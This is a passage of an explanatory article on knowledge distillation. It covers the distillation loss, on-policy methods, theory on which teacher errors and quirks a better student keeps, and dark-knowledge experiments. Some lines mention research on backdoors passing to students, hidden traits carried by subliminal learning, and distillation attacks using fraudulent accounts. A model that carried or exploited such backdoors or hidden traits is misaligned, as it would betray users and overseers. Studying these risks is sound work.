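# What a student that surpasses its teacher inherits from the teacher's values and quirks

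## How distillation works, and what counts as surpassing or inheriting

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large, expensive one, though they also use it to merge several specialised models into one. The student usually ends up a little worse than its teacher. Occasionally it ends up better, which is odd given that it was trained to imitate the teacher, and this raises the question of whether such a student still has the teacher's mistakes, habits and values.

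Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named distillation and gave it its usual form. They built on work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, who compressed an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged) into a single network. They pointed out that a trained classifier shown a picture of a BMW assigns a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The teacher's full set of probabilities, called soft labels, therefore shows which classes it treats as similar, while an ordinary label records only the right class. Researchers call this extra information, held in the probabilities of the wrong answers, dark knowledge.

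### The loss and the temperature

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. Take three classes with logits 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the combined probability of the two wrong classes rises from 13 percent to about a third, so they have more influence on training.

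The standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is a weighted sum:

L = α · CE(y, q) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(p(T) ‖ q(T))

Here y is the true label, p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. CE is cross-entropy, which for a single true label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the right class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. The training signal from soft labels shrinks as 1/T² when the temperature T rises, and the factor T² offsets this.

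Suppose the first class is correct and a student has logits 4, 0 and 2. It gives the right answer the same probability as the teacher above does, but swaps the probabilities of the two wrong answers. Its true-label term is 0.14, the same as the teacher's would be, so the label doesn't favor either set of probabilities. The teacher term, before weighting, is 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2. Raising the temperature makes the student copy more of the teacher, including the parts that may be noise. When Hinton and colleagues made their student too small to capture everything the teacher had learned, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones.

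If the weight α on the true labels is above zero, a student can beat its teacher simply by learning from those labels, so we learn little about imitation from such a result. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), which studies whether backdoors (planted behaviours that a trigger sets off) reach a student, uses an even mixture at T = 2. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) sets α to zero in its main experiments, so the student learns only from the teacher.

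### Three channels from teacher to student

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Predicting each token is therefore a classification problem over the whole vocabulary, and the teacher term of the loss applies at each position in the text. Developers differ in whose text they use and how much of the teacher's output they give the student.

In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in a given text. Google DeepMind trains its open Gemma models this way. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes the basic version, which minimizes the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities. This takes a lot of computing resources with a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, so the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling 256 entries per token in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, setting the rest to zero and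 rescaling. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's pre-training, the long first phase on general text, as similar to Gemma 3's. Logit distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its simple form, a shared vocabulary.

Sequence distillation needs neither, because the student trains on text the teacher writes, as it would on text by a person. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many commercial interfaces do not expose probabilities, so anyone working from a closed model may have no alternative. According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), most of the recent distillation of language models uses teacher-written text, including work by Meta, Qwen and DeepSeek. Some of it happens against the wishes of the teacher's owner. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers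 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. Anthropic also says in the announcement that leading labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

Training on text also lets the developer filter the teacher's outputs. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba started the reasoning training of its largest models with solutions from an earlier model, after removing those with wrong final answers, heavy repetition or obvious guesswork. A student trained on the remaining solutions imitates an improved version of its teacher.

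Both methods usually train the student on text it did not write. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) connects the resulting problem to an older result about imitation, which is that an error rate of ε per step can, in the worst case, lead to total error on the order of εn² over n steps, because one mistake can put the student in situations its examples don't cover. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher only scores it. The update makes a token less likely if the student gave it probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, and more likely if those numbers are reversed.

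The usual objective here is the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which weights each disagreement by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. It penalizes the student for producing text that is improbable under the teacher. Song and Zheng point out that when training scores only the tokens the student sampled, an alternative that is likely under the teacher but that the student almost never samples gets little direct correction. If that holds for habits as well as for answers, a teacher's quirk could fail to reach the student just because the student never samples it.

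On-policy distillation has spread quickly. Qwen3's smaller models train on teacher-written text and then on-policy, which takes about a tenth of the computing hours of the full four-stage process used for the large models. In 2026 several developers adopted on-policy distillation to merge specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model learned from more than ten teachers, with a comparison over the full vocabulary at each token, so the training signal covers even the tokens the student didn't try at each position it reaches. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve teachers and assigning each prompt to exactly one of them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives two more examples, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

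### Surpassing: better than what?

People use "the student surpassed" for at least three different comparisons, and the evidence for them is of very unequal strength.

In the strict sense, a student surpasses its teacher when it does better on the same test. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the student having a lower expected error than its teacher after learning from it. The paper also uses a measure called performance gap recovered, which takes the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student would have reached on true labels, and gives the fraction of it that the student closes when trained by the teacher. Any value above zero means the student beat its teacher. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student trained on true labels 80, and the student trained by the teacher 70, the gap recovered is one half.

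A much more common claim is that distillation beats ordinary training, meaning that the student does better than it would have done without a teacher. In the field's best-known example, from Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when trained to match the large one's soft labels. Distillation roughly halved the student's errors but still left it slightly worse than the teacher. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the network that made 146 errors was also trained without regularisation, a safeguard against overfitting. A better teacher does not always increase the benefit. Song and Zheng cite scaling experiments in which, for a fixed student size and amount of training text, improving the teacher beyond a certain point made the student worse.

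When developers merge specialists into one student, the student typically beats its teachers on some tasks and loses to them on others. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares the student with the best available teacher on twelve benchmarks and finds it ahead on eight and behind on four. On problems from a February 2025 mathematics tournament, the student's score rose from 76.9 to 84.4, above the teacher's 82.6. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it rose from 42.5 to 45.4, still well below the teacher's 51.7.

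On five of the twelve benchmarks, the best teacher was the student before distillation. The student's largest gain, 4.1 points on a set of hard chat prompts, was on one of these five, so it is a gain over its own earlier version. Several of its other leads are below one point. By default, Xiaomi's method also adds a reward for correct outcomes to the teachers' scores, so the student had a second source of correction, much as it would if the loss included true labels. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports a similar pattern with six specialists that had drifted far from the student. The merged model came close to each specialist in that specialist's own domain and beat one of them.

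All of this concerns surpassing. None of these comparisons shows whether the student took on anything from its teachers besides skill.

### Inheriting: what, and compared with whom?

Developers want a student to learn its teacher's skills, but the student may also inherit errors, dispositions and quirks. An error here is a particular mistake, such as calling one specific photograph of a truck a bus. Dispositions are tendencies to act or choose in a certain way across many situations, such as avoiding harm even when that means giving something up. Developers sometimes pass these on deliberately. Xiaomi, for example, included safety alignment among the domains for which it trained teachers. Quirks are peculiar habits that serve no purpose in the task, such as doubting today's date or giving the wrong name when asked who one is. The Gemma reports mention removing examples of mistaken self-identification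 from the post-training data.

Such filtering can catch only what a human or automatic reader can spot. A hidden trait is a disposition or quirk that a reader could not detect in the training data, and experiments on subliminal learning show that such a trait can pass through data unrelated to it in meaning. On-policy distillation is even harder to inspect, because the student writes all the text and the teacher supplies only numbers.

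Agreement between student and teacher is a poor measure of inheritance, because good models agree whenever they are both right. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained models whose accuracies are 55, 75 and 95 percent. The 55 percent model can agree with the best one on at most 60 percent of questions, because they can agree only on the 55 percent it gets right and the 5 percent the best model gets wrong. The 75 percent model must agree with the best one on at least 70 percent, because their errors together cover no more than 30 percent. Raw agreement therefore makes the 75 percent model look like the better copy, although neither model copied anything. Models may also share mistakes if a question is misleading or they learned from the same flawed data.

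Their remedy is to train another student by the same procedure from a different, independent teacher. If both students agree equally often with the original teacher, the agreement comes from general competence. Only extra agreement from the original teacher's own student counts as fidelity, which is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, whether or not they are correct.

Testing whether a student inherited a disposition or quirk requires a control teacher that matches the original in everything except that trait. If a teacher constantly doubts the date, its student does so in 12 percent of conversations, and a student of the control teacher does so in 11 percent, the one-point difference is little evidence of inheritance. A student trained with no teacher shows what the student's own data and starting point produce, but comparing against it can't separate the trait from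 side effects of distillation, such as a change in how confident or long-winded the student becomes. *Inherited or Learned?* includes no-teacher and text-only students among its comparisons. Reports on commercial models rarely include any of these controls, so a habit shared by two released models is weak evidence of inheritance.

### Why a better student cannot be a perfect copy

Stanton and colleagues also explain why surpassing is puzzling. Distillation trains a student to match its teacher, and a student that matched perfectly would give the same answers and get the same score. A student that scores higher must therefore have failed to match its teacher on some inputs.

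The argument applies when teacher and student face the same inputs and the student learns from the teacher's unaltered outputs. It doesn't apply to filtered text, as in the Qwen example, or to a form of self-distillation that Song and Zheng describe, in which a copy of the student acts as teacher after seeing the solution to the problem. A student could match that teacher perfectly and still beat the same model working without the solution. When both conditions hold, every gain comes from answering differently from the teacher, and the student's lead equals the share of questions that only the student gets right minus the share that only the teacher gets right.

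A student can surpass its teacher while differing from it only slightly. If the teacher answers 76 of 100 questions correctly and the student answers 80, the student must differ on at least four of the teacher's 24 mistakes, but it could repeat the other 20. In practice, students often differ much more than they need to, even when they have the capacity to match the teacher. But a different answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show how the student will behave when a user mentions the date or asks for something harmful.

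Wu and colleagues argue that the usual explanation, that soft labels help by smoothing out noise, does not account for why students don't simply inherit the teacher's biases. Whether a student inherits them probably depends on how it comes to differ from its teacher. If it improves by averaging out the teacher's random errors, the teacher's consistent habits should not average out with them. If it improves because true labels or rewards correct it, the correction is limited to what they cover. Graded mathematics problems, for example, do not cover a model's answers about the date.

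## Mathematical models of students that beat their teachers

Linear regression is about the simplest setting in which a student can beat its teacher, and it lets us calculate which of the teacher's errors the student inherits. Most of the theory concerns self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same architecture and usually train on the same inputs, so a gain can't come from a bigger model or new data. Nearly all of the theorems are about students surpassing their teachers, and we have to work out most of what they imply about inheritance from the formulas.

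### Shrinking the predictions twice

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty, which is a constant c times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty makes the model less likely to fit noise. To see how, we can split the inputs into independent directions, each a combination of features. Every direction has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how much the inputs vary along it. If z is the part of the labels that lies along one direction and w is the model's weight there, the model predicts √λ · w, and ridge regression minimizes

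(z − √λ · w)² + c · w²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = √λ · z / (λ + c), so the prediction is

√λ · w = z · λ / (λ + c)

Fitting the teacher therefore multiplies this part of the labels by λ/(λ + c), which is always below 1. The student trains on the teacher's predictions with the same penalty, so the factor applies again and the student predicts z · (λ/(λ + c))². With c = 1, a direction with eigenvalue 9 keeps 90 percent of its size in the teacher and 81 percent in the student, while a direction with eigenvalue 1 keeps 50 percent in the teacher and 25 percent in the student. Random label noise affects all directions, but the useful signal often lies mostly in those with large eigenvalues, so noise tends to dominate in the directions that shrink most.

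*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020), the first theoretical analysis of self-distillation, is the source of this account. It derives the repeated factor for a much wider class of models that includes nonlinear functions. In each round, c is set to whatever value brings the training error to a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, c is also zero, the factor is 1 everywhere, and each student is a perfect copy of its teacher. In this model, a student can improve only because the penalty stops it from fitting its teacher exactly.

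As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model's predictions have three parts: the task, some noise, and a quirk. The task and the quirk lie along strong directions with eigenvalue 9, the noise lies along a weak direction with eigenvalue 1, and c is 1 throughout.

| | Task | Noise | Quirk | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9.00 |
| Student | 8.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 7.85 |
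| Student of the student | 7.29 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 10.22 |

The student beats its teacher, with a squared error of 7.85 against 9. Its error on the task itself rises from 1 to 3.61, but losing half of the noise more than makes up for this. The student keeps 90 percent of the quirk. The quirk is two ninths as large as the task part in the teacher, the student and the student's own student, so it doesn't shrink relative to the task.

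A second round makes things worse, because little noise is left to remove and the task part keeps shrinking. Mobahi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in practice. When they fitted 11 noisy points from a sine wave, self-distillation first improved the curve, then flattened it too much, and eventually reduced it to zero. They also ran more than ten rounds with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. Test accuracy rose, then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell.

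### Gradient descent and exaggerated confidence

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each reduce the error, and they often stop before the error reaches its minimum. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, showed that this kind of training produces a similar effect without any explicit penalty. In linear regression, a model that starts from zero and trains for a time t has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to its final value along a direction with eigenvalue λ. Strong directions converge first. If the teacher stops at time T and the student then trains on its predictions, the student's fraction is the product

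(1 − e^(−λt)) · (1 − e^(−λT))

With eigenvalues of 9 and 1 again, and both models trained for half a unit of time, the teacher covers 99 percent of the distance along the strong direction and 39 percent along the weak one. The student covers 98 percent and 15 percent. If we stopped the teacher slightly earlier, when it had covered 98 percent along the strong direction, it would still have covered 35 percent along the weak one. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that whenever the two models have learned a stronger direction equally well, the student has learned less of a weaker one, so distillation has a different effect from stopping the teacher early.

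Mobahi and colleagues argued that early stopping works against the effect of distillation. They defined early stopping as accepting a larger training error in a single fit, which does not shrink the weak directions disproportionately. Nagarajan and colleagues found that distillation amplifies the effect of early stopping when models are trained by gradient descent. They checked this on a small network trained on handwritten digits by tracking its weights along random pairs of directions. In almost all pairs, the student relied more heavily on the stronger direction than its teacher did.

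The paper's other main finding is that students usually exaggerated their teacher's confidence levels. This came from comparing the probability that teacher and student gave to the teacher's top answer in more than 20 combinations of models and datasets. In image classification, students tended to be even less sure where the teacher was unsure, while in text classification they were often even more sure where the teacher was already confident. This happened in self-distillation too, where the student had the capacity to match its teacher. The pattern did not appear in four text settings where teacher and student had different architectures, and in four image settings it appeared on test examples but not on training examples.

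The researchers gave 20 percent of the CIFAR-100 training images a wrong label. The teacher reached 69.8 percent accuracy on the test set. A student with the same architecture, trained only on the teacher's probabilities, reached 72.7 percent. It therefore surpassed the teacher in the strict sense, without using correct labels in its own training. The teacher was unsure about the mislabelled images, and the student was even less confident. The student matched 95.6 percent of the training labels, compared with the teacher's 99.9 percent, so it had memorized fewer of the wrong ones. In a comparable experiment with the original labels, the gain was smaller, from 72.5 to 74.6 percent.

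In other experiments, distillation didn't help. A student on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, matched its teacher's score of 69.35 percent, and a small language model that judged whether two questions mean the same thing fell from 83.5 to 82.5. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that distillation hurts when the teacher hasn't fitted its own training labels well enough. When they tested this on CIFAR-100, distillation helped the student of a teacher that had fitted all of the training data but hurt the student of one that had fitted only half. A plausible reason is that the second teacher had not finished learning some useful directions, which distillation then shrank further, as in the last row of the table above.

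The confidence results suggest that a student may exaggerate a teacher's habit as well as inherit it. The comparison uses the teacher's top answer, right or wrong, so a student that becomes even more confident than a confident teacher could also be more confident in the teacher's mistakes. Because the comparison covers only the top answer, it doesn't show what happens to dark knowledge, the information in the probabilities the teacher gives to other answers.

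### How much weight the teacher should get

Suppose a student trains on the teacher's predictions with weight ξ and on the original labels with weight 1 − ξ. In ridge regression, if the teacher and student use the same penalty, the student's predictions are a weighted average of the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained only on the teacher's predictions.

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) works out the trade-off in choosing ξ, the weight on the teacher's predictions. As ξ rises from 0 to 1, the student's error from random noise falls, but its predictions move further from the truth on average because the signal shrinks too. The best ξ rises with label noise and can exceed 1, in which case the original labels get a negative weight and the student trains to move away from them.

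Even an aggressive correction with ξ = 2 removes much less of an error along a strong direction than along a weak one. Suppose the labels along a weak direction are pure noise and the teacher keeps half of it. The training target, which is twice the teacher's prediction minus the label, is then exactly zero, so the noise vanishes. Along a strong direction where the teacher keeps 90 percent of a quirk, the same weights leave the student with 80 percent of the teacher's quirk.

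Das and Sanghavi also trained the last layer of pretrained image and text classifiers on data with 30 or 50 percent wrong labels. On several datasets, values of ξ above 1 worked best. With ξ = 1, the student was no better than its teacher when the labels were clean, and its advantage grew as more labels were corrupted. They also proved that, for classifiers with two balanced classes, the student is more accurate than its teacher within a specific range of corruption rates.

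Das and Sanghavi give a condition under which the best student beats even the best-tuned ridge model, so tuning the teacher's penalty better would not always make distillation unnecessary. In the illustration above, for example, the best single ridge fit to the same labels uses a penalty of about 1.6 and has a squared error of about 8.2, compared with the student's 7.85.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) proved more general guarantees in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*. They showed that the best mixture strictly beats the teacher whenever a small change in the penalty would change the teacher's error. It was already clear that the best ξ could never do worse, since setting ξ = 0 gives back the teacher. Their paper showed that it nearly always does better, with almost no assumptions about the data, and even on test data from a different distribution. The best ξ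 is positive if a slightly larger penalty would have reduced the teacher's error, and negative if it would have increased the error because the teacher had already shrunk its predictions too much.

A negative ξ can make a quirk stronger. Without its noise, the earlier teacher has parts 9, 0 and 2 and a squared error of 5. A student that only imitates it gets 8.1, 0 and 1.8, with an error of 6.85. The best weight on the teacher is about −0.59, which gives 9.53, 0 and 2.12 and an error of 4.71. This student beats its teacher with a quirk 6 percent larger than the teacher's, because the correction that restores the task part also enlarges everything else along equally strong directions. Ordinary distillation keeps ξ between 0 and 1, but on the real datasets that Dang and colleagues tested, the best ξ fell in that interval for only a narrow range of penalties.

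### Repeated rounds

Mobahi and colleagues found that too many rounds of self-distillation do harm, but their students learned from the teacher alone. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) gives each round its own weight ξ. With the best weights, an extra round can never raise the error, because some choice of weights always makes that round redundant.

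Repeated distillation can provably produce large gains. In one family of problems with r directions, the best ridge model has at least 0.98 · r times the error that r rounds of distillation can reach. Most of the improvement comes from lower noise. The guarantee relative to a single round is much weaker, because its constant is so small that an improvement is guaranteed only when r is above about 517. On real regression tasks from a public repository, repeated distillation cut the error by up to 47 percent.

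The large theoretical gain requires that the truth lie entirely along the strongest direction and that no two directions be equally strong. The second condition matters for inheritance because the weights multiply each direction by an amount that depends only on its eigenvalue, so two directions with the same eigenvalue always get the same multiplier. In the illustration, the task and the quirk are equally strong, so no number of rounds with any choice of weights will change the ratio between them.

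This limit holds for many methods besides distillation. In *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) studied every method that rescales each direction according to its eigenvalue, a class that includes ridge regression and gradient descent. In the data they considered, s directions stand out, each with a different strength, from a background where all directions are equal. With very large datasets, s rounds of distillation reach the lowest error that any method in the class can achieve, and fewer rounds do not. When no direction stands out, a well-tuned ridge model is the best in the class, so distillation adds nothing.

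The optimal procedure is quite different from normal practice. Every round needs its own penalty, and all but one of the penalties are negative, so they reward large weights. Lecoiu and colleagues provide a way to estimate these settings from data. But even the best method in the class has to treat a quirk like any useful pattern of the same strength.

### Learning without any labels

Someone who distils a closed commercial model typically has neither its training labels nor its training inputs. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) analysed a simple version of this situation, in which the student gets fresh inputs and the teacher's predictions for them. A student that only imitates the teacher may do better than it, but can also do much worse. For example, if the teacher's regularisation penalty was too high, imitation shrinks the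 signal further.

A weighted combination of the teacher's and the student's predictions does better than the teacher for almost any pair of penalties if the weight is right, even when the fresh inputs come from a different distribution. More fresh inputs don't always help. Finding the right weight requires a small set of examples with true labels, because unlabelled inputs and the teacher's predictions aren't enough.

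In the illustration, the teacher's outputs would be the same if the truth were 10, 0 and 2.2 instead of 10, 0 and 0. The supposed quirk would then be real knowledge that the student should keep. A developer who wants to remove the quirk therefore needs information beyond the teacher's predictions.

### Teachers and students with different abilities

Wu and colleagues study a linear model in which the teacher and student can represent different things, unlike in self-distillation. The two train on separate sets of examples, making one pass through the data. Wu and colleagues bound the student's error by a sum of three terms.

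One part, misalignment, comes from useful features that the teacher can't represent. The teacher's predictions contain no information about these features, so the student can't learn them from those predictions even with unlimited data. In a sense, the student inherits the teacher's omission, and it does worse than it would have done if trained on true labels.

The second part is propagated teacher error. The student copies the teacher's errors one for one along directions it has learned, but most of the teacher's error disappears along the weaker directions it hasn't learned. The third part, optimization error, is the student's failure to fit its teacher, and it falls as the number of teacher-labelled examples grows.

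Wu and colleagues use this split to prove that a student can beat its teacher. The proof assumes that both models can represent the truth, that the truth lies along a small number of strong directions, and that the student has enough examples. The student then copies the teacher's errors along those few directions and avoids much of the noise elsewhere. Longer training doesn't always help, because the student gradually learns weaker directions and copies the teacher's noise there too. In the paper's simulations, the best student came from the middle of training.

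Whether the student filters out a teacher's error depends on the error's direction, not its cause. If random noise shifts the teacher along a strong direction, the student copies that error in full, just as it would copy a quirk.

### A student that inherits its teacher's regularisation

In one solvable model, the student inherits a general tendency from its teacher. *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation* (Saglietti and Zdeborová, 2020) considers data points that form two overlapping clouds, one containing a fifth of the data. The teacher is a linear classifier with a ridge penalty. The student is a smaller linear classifier, with half of its weights fixed at zero. It has no penalty and learns only from the teacher's probabilities.

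The student was trained without a penalty on its weights but behaved as if it had one. Its weights stayed small because it was matching a regularised teacher's probabilities, which stay away from 0 and 1. With plenty of data, the penalty that produced the best teacher also produced the best student. These teachers differ only in their penalty, so each serves as a control teacher for the others.

This student was weaker than its teacher and did not surpass it. When the teacher was ridge-regularised, the student did no better than one with its own well-tuned penalty, and with little data it did worse. When the teacher instead had the lowest error that any method could achieve, the student came close to the best possible result for a model of its size, which direct tuning could not reach. Saglietti and Zdeborová used a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, though simulations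 agreed with its predictions. They caution that the results may not carry over to more complex networks.

So a student can pick up a general tendency that isn't in its own loss function. But this tendency is visible in the training data, because a teacher with a stronger penalty gives less extreme probabilities on all examples. We can therefore learn little about hidden traits from this result.

### What follows for quirks and dispositions

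These models support the earlier expectation that random errors fade while consistent habits survive, and they explain why. Random error is spread over many directions, most of them weak, so the student loses much of it. A habit that the teacher shows in the same way on many common inputs lies along a strong direction, so the student keeps nearly all of it. Surpassing the teacher is therefore no evidence that the student has lost the teacher's quirks.

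A direction's strength depends on the student's training inputs. If the quirk in the illustration had an eigenvalue of 1 because the relevant inputs were rare, the student would keep only half of it. A developer might therefore weaken a quirk by choosing inputs that rarely bring it out.

True labels can also help if they don't contain the quirk. In self-distillation they often do, since the teacher learned from the same labels. If the student gave equal weight to the teacher and to labels free of the quirk, its target along that direction would fall from 2 to 1, and it would end up with 0.9, or 45 percent of the teacher's quirk.

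Some of this plausibly applies to neural networks. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models with fixed features, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is roughly similar. But that approximation doesn't account for networks learning new features. A network that does so during distillation could separate a quirk and a skill that a linear model has to treat alike, or link traits that were previously separate.

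The models also predict little about behaviour outside the training data. If the inputs don't vary along some direction, its eigenvalue is zero, and a linear student that starts from zero learns nothing there. Such a student, trained on mathematics problems, could not pick up its teacher's habit of doubting the date, as long as the two lie along separate directions. But a language model doesn't start from zero, and it uses many of the same weights for both subjects, so training on one can change how it behaves on the other. A separate theorem covers the special case of students that share their teacher's starting weights.

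Dispositions are even harder to fit into this framework. In regression, an error is a number along a known direction, whereas a tendency to avoid harm shows up in choices across many different situations, and none of these papers shows how to measure its eigenvalue. Without one, we can't use the theory to predict whether a particular disposition would survive like the quirk in the illustration or fade like the noise.

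## Experiments on dark knowledge and label smoothing

Part of a student's gain may come from training on soft labels of any kind, rather than from anything its teacher has learned. Label smoothing softens labels without a teacher by mixing the correct label with a small uniform probability for every class. With ten classes and 10 percent smoothing, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. This regularises the network by discouraging extreme confidence, and it often makes a classifier slightly more accurate on new data.

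If a student gains as much from targets made without a teacher as it does from distillation, the gain doesn't depend on copying the teacher's errors or habits. Researchers have argued for years about how much of the gain from distillation requires a teacher. Most of their experiments measure only whether the student is more accurate than its teacher, or than a student trained the ordinary way. A few also measure how closely the student resembles its teacher.

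### How the two methods are related

Distillation and label smoothing have almost the same loss. Let y be the true label, q the student's probabilities, u the uniform distribution over K classes and ε the amount of smoothing. Cross-entropy adds up −log q over the classes, weighted by the target, so the loss for a mixed target splits in two:

CE((1 − ε) · y + ε · u, q) = (1 − ε) · CE(y, q) + ε · CE(u, q)

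The last cross-entropy equals KL(u ‖ q) plus a constant that doesn't affect training. The label smoothing loss is therefore the standard distillation loss at T = 1, with weight 1 − ε on the true labels and a "teacher" that gives every class a probability of 1/K. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) pointed this out and described distillation as label smoothing with a learned distribution.

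The teacher in the earlier example gives three classes probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If we mix these equally with the true label, the targets are 0.933, 0.059 and 0.008. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The correct class gets the same target either way, but the other two classes split the remainder differently. Over a whole dataset, a teacher also takes more probability away from the correct class on images where it is unsure, while label smoothing takes the same amount on every image.

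Yuan and colleagues also argued that a high temperature makes the teacher's probabilities more uniform and so brings distillation closer to label smoothing. That holds if we soften only the teacher's outputs. The usual loss softens the student's outputs too, and Hinton and colleagues had already worked out what happens then. At high temperatures, the gradient for class i is approximately

(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (K · T²)

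where zᵢ and vᵢ are the student's and the teacher's logits, each set shifted to average zero. Training then pushes every student logit towards the teacher's, even for very unlikely classes. A target can look almost uniform and still contain all of the teacher's dark knowledge.

### Learning about a digit the student never saw

The most striking evidence for dark knowledge comes from an experiment in which Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still received the teacher's soft labels for the other digits, which give some 2s, for example, a higher probability of being a 3 than other 2s. It misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for 3, the constant added to that class's logit, was much too low. After the researchers raised the bias by 3.5, the student classified 98.6 percent of the threes correctly.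 They chose 3.5 using the test set, so this result is somewhat inflated. When the training images contained only 7s and 8s, the student still classified 86.8 percent of all digits correctly after a similar correction.

Label smoothing could not have taught the student to recognize a 3, because a uniform target contains no information about what a 3 looks like. But the student did not surpass its teacher. It made 109 errors even with the corrected bias, compared with the teacher's 67. Any teacher that classified digits well would probably have passed on the skill the student inherited.

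Hinton and colleagues found a similar effect in speech recognition. A network trained on 3 percent of the data classified 44.5 percent of short stretches of audio correctly when it learned from ordinary labels. With soft labels from a network trained on all the data, it reached 57.0 percent, close to that network's 58.9 percent. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that soft labels can also leak knowledge about memorized data that the student never sees.

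### The multi-view theory

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed a way for dark knowledge to make a student better than its teacher. They start from the idea that most pictures contain several clues to the right answer. We can recognise a car by its wheels, its headlights or its windows, but a photograph from the front may not show the wheels.

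Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. Let's say that these are wheels and headlights for cars, and eyes and ears for cats. In each class, 80 percent of the pictures show both features, 10 percent show only the first and 10 percent only the second. Every picture also has a faint trace of one feature from the other class, as when a headlight looks a bit like a cat's eye. Training then goes as follows:

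1. A network that learns from ordinary labels quickly picks up one feature per class. Its random starting weights determine which one. This is enough to classify 90 percent of the training pictures.
2. Pictures that the network already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to further training. The remaining 10 percent are too few to teach it the missing features, so it memorizes them. It ends up with 100 percent accuracy on the training pictures and 90 percent on new ones.
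3. Networks with different starting weights miss different features, so an ensemble of enough networks has all of them.
4. When the ensemble processes a car with a headlight like a cat's eye, it gives "cat" a small score. A student that recognises cats only by their ears gives no such score. To match the ensemble it has to learn about eyes, even though it already classifies the picture correctly.

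Self-distillation does the same on a smaller scale. In the proof, the student first trains on ordinary labels and then on the outputs of a teacher with different starting weights. Each has learned a random half of the features by then, so the student ends up with about three quarters. In the example, this would cut its error on new pictures from 10 percent to about 5.

Such a student surpasses its teacher by learning the features that the teacher relies on while keeping its own. The theory assumes that every feature is a genuine clue. If a teacher relied on a misleading feature, such as a watermark that appears on many car photographs, the student would presumably inherit it by the same mechanism.

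The theorems cover two-layer networks and artificial data, but Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for the effect in ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, ten networks of one type averaged 76.4 percent accuracy, and an ensemble of the ten reached 81.1 percent. A student of the ensemble reached 79.0 percent, and a self-distilled student reached 78.1 percent. Combining the ten original networks added almost five points, while combining ten students of the ensemble added only 1.4. We would expect this smaller gain if each student had already learned most of the features.

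They also tried models with fixed features, which are closely related to the linear models in the previous section. Among these, self-distillation beat the best of ten single models in only 3 of 13 cases. Das and Sanghavi similarly found that pure imitation brought no gain when the labels were clean. Real networks' gains on clean data therefore probably depend on learning new features, which the shrinkage account leaves out.

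### Scrambling the wrong answers

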